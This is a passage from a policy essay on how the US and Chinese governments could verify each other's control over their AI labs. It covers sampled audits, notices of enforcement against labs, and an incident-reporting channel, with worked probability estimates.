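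Since the companies choose their own auditors, a rival would not trust these summaries. Each government could let the other choose two of every ten summaries and ask detailed questions about them. If two of the ten were false, and questioning always exposed a false one, a random choice would catch at least one of them 38 per cent of the time. Over four rounds, the chance would rise to 85 per cent. However, the summaries would provide little evidence of government control unless some of them recorded a change that a lab had resisted and officials had insisted on.

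By giving notice of enforcement, a government could use real disputes with its labs as evidence, without having to stage any. When officials stopped a release or a training run, they could tell the other government what they had stopped, why, and what the lab would have to do to resume. They could also say whether their own military and intelligence agencies had lost access. A notice alone would be weak evidence because it is easy to send, but the rival could compare it with what the lab did. Such an explanation would have been useful after the order of 12 June.

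Domestic politics could make such notices difficult to send. Critics in Congress might accuse an administration of reporting American companies to Beijing, and a lab might argue in court that officials had restrained it to please a foreign government. Officials could reduce that risk by publishing most of the notice at home at the same time. Secret notices would avoid the political trouble, but fewer independent people could then alert the rival to a false one.

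The incident channel could also help an honest government that loses control of a lab. Xiao warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and a government could likewise mistake a lab's disobedience for a rival government's treachery. Suppose Washington learns that a Chinese lab has broken an agreement, and thinks it equally likely that Beijing approved the violation or could not prevent it. Suppose also that Beijing would report the violation first 50 per cent of the time if it had not approved it, and 5 per cent of the time if it had. An early report would then raise the probability that Beijing was honest from 50 to 91 per cent.

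Beijing would still have to admit that it had lost control of a lab, and Washington might refuse to sign anything further until Beijing regained control. But a government that promptly warned its rival would have a much better excuse than one that claimed it couldn't control the lab only after spies had found the training run. The two governments would first have to agree on which incidents to report and how quickly, and by mid-November they had not published any such rules.
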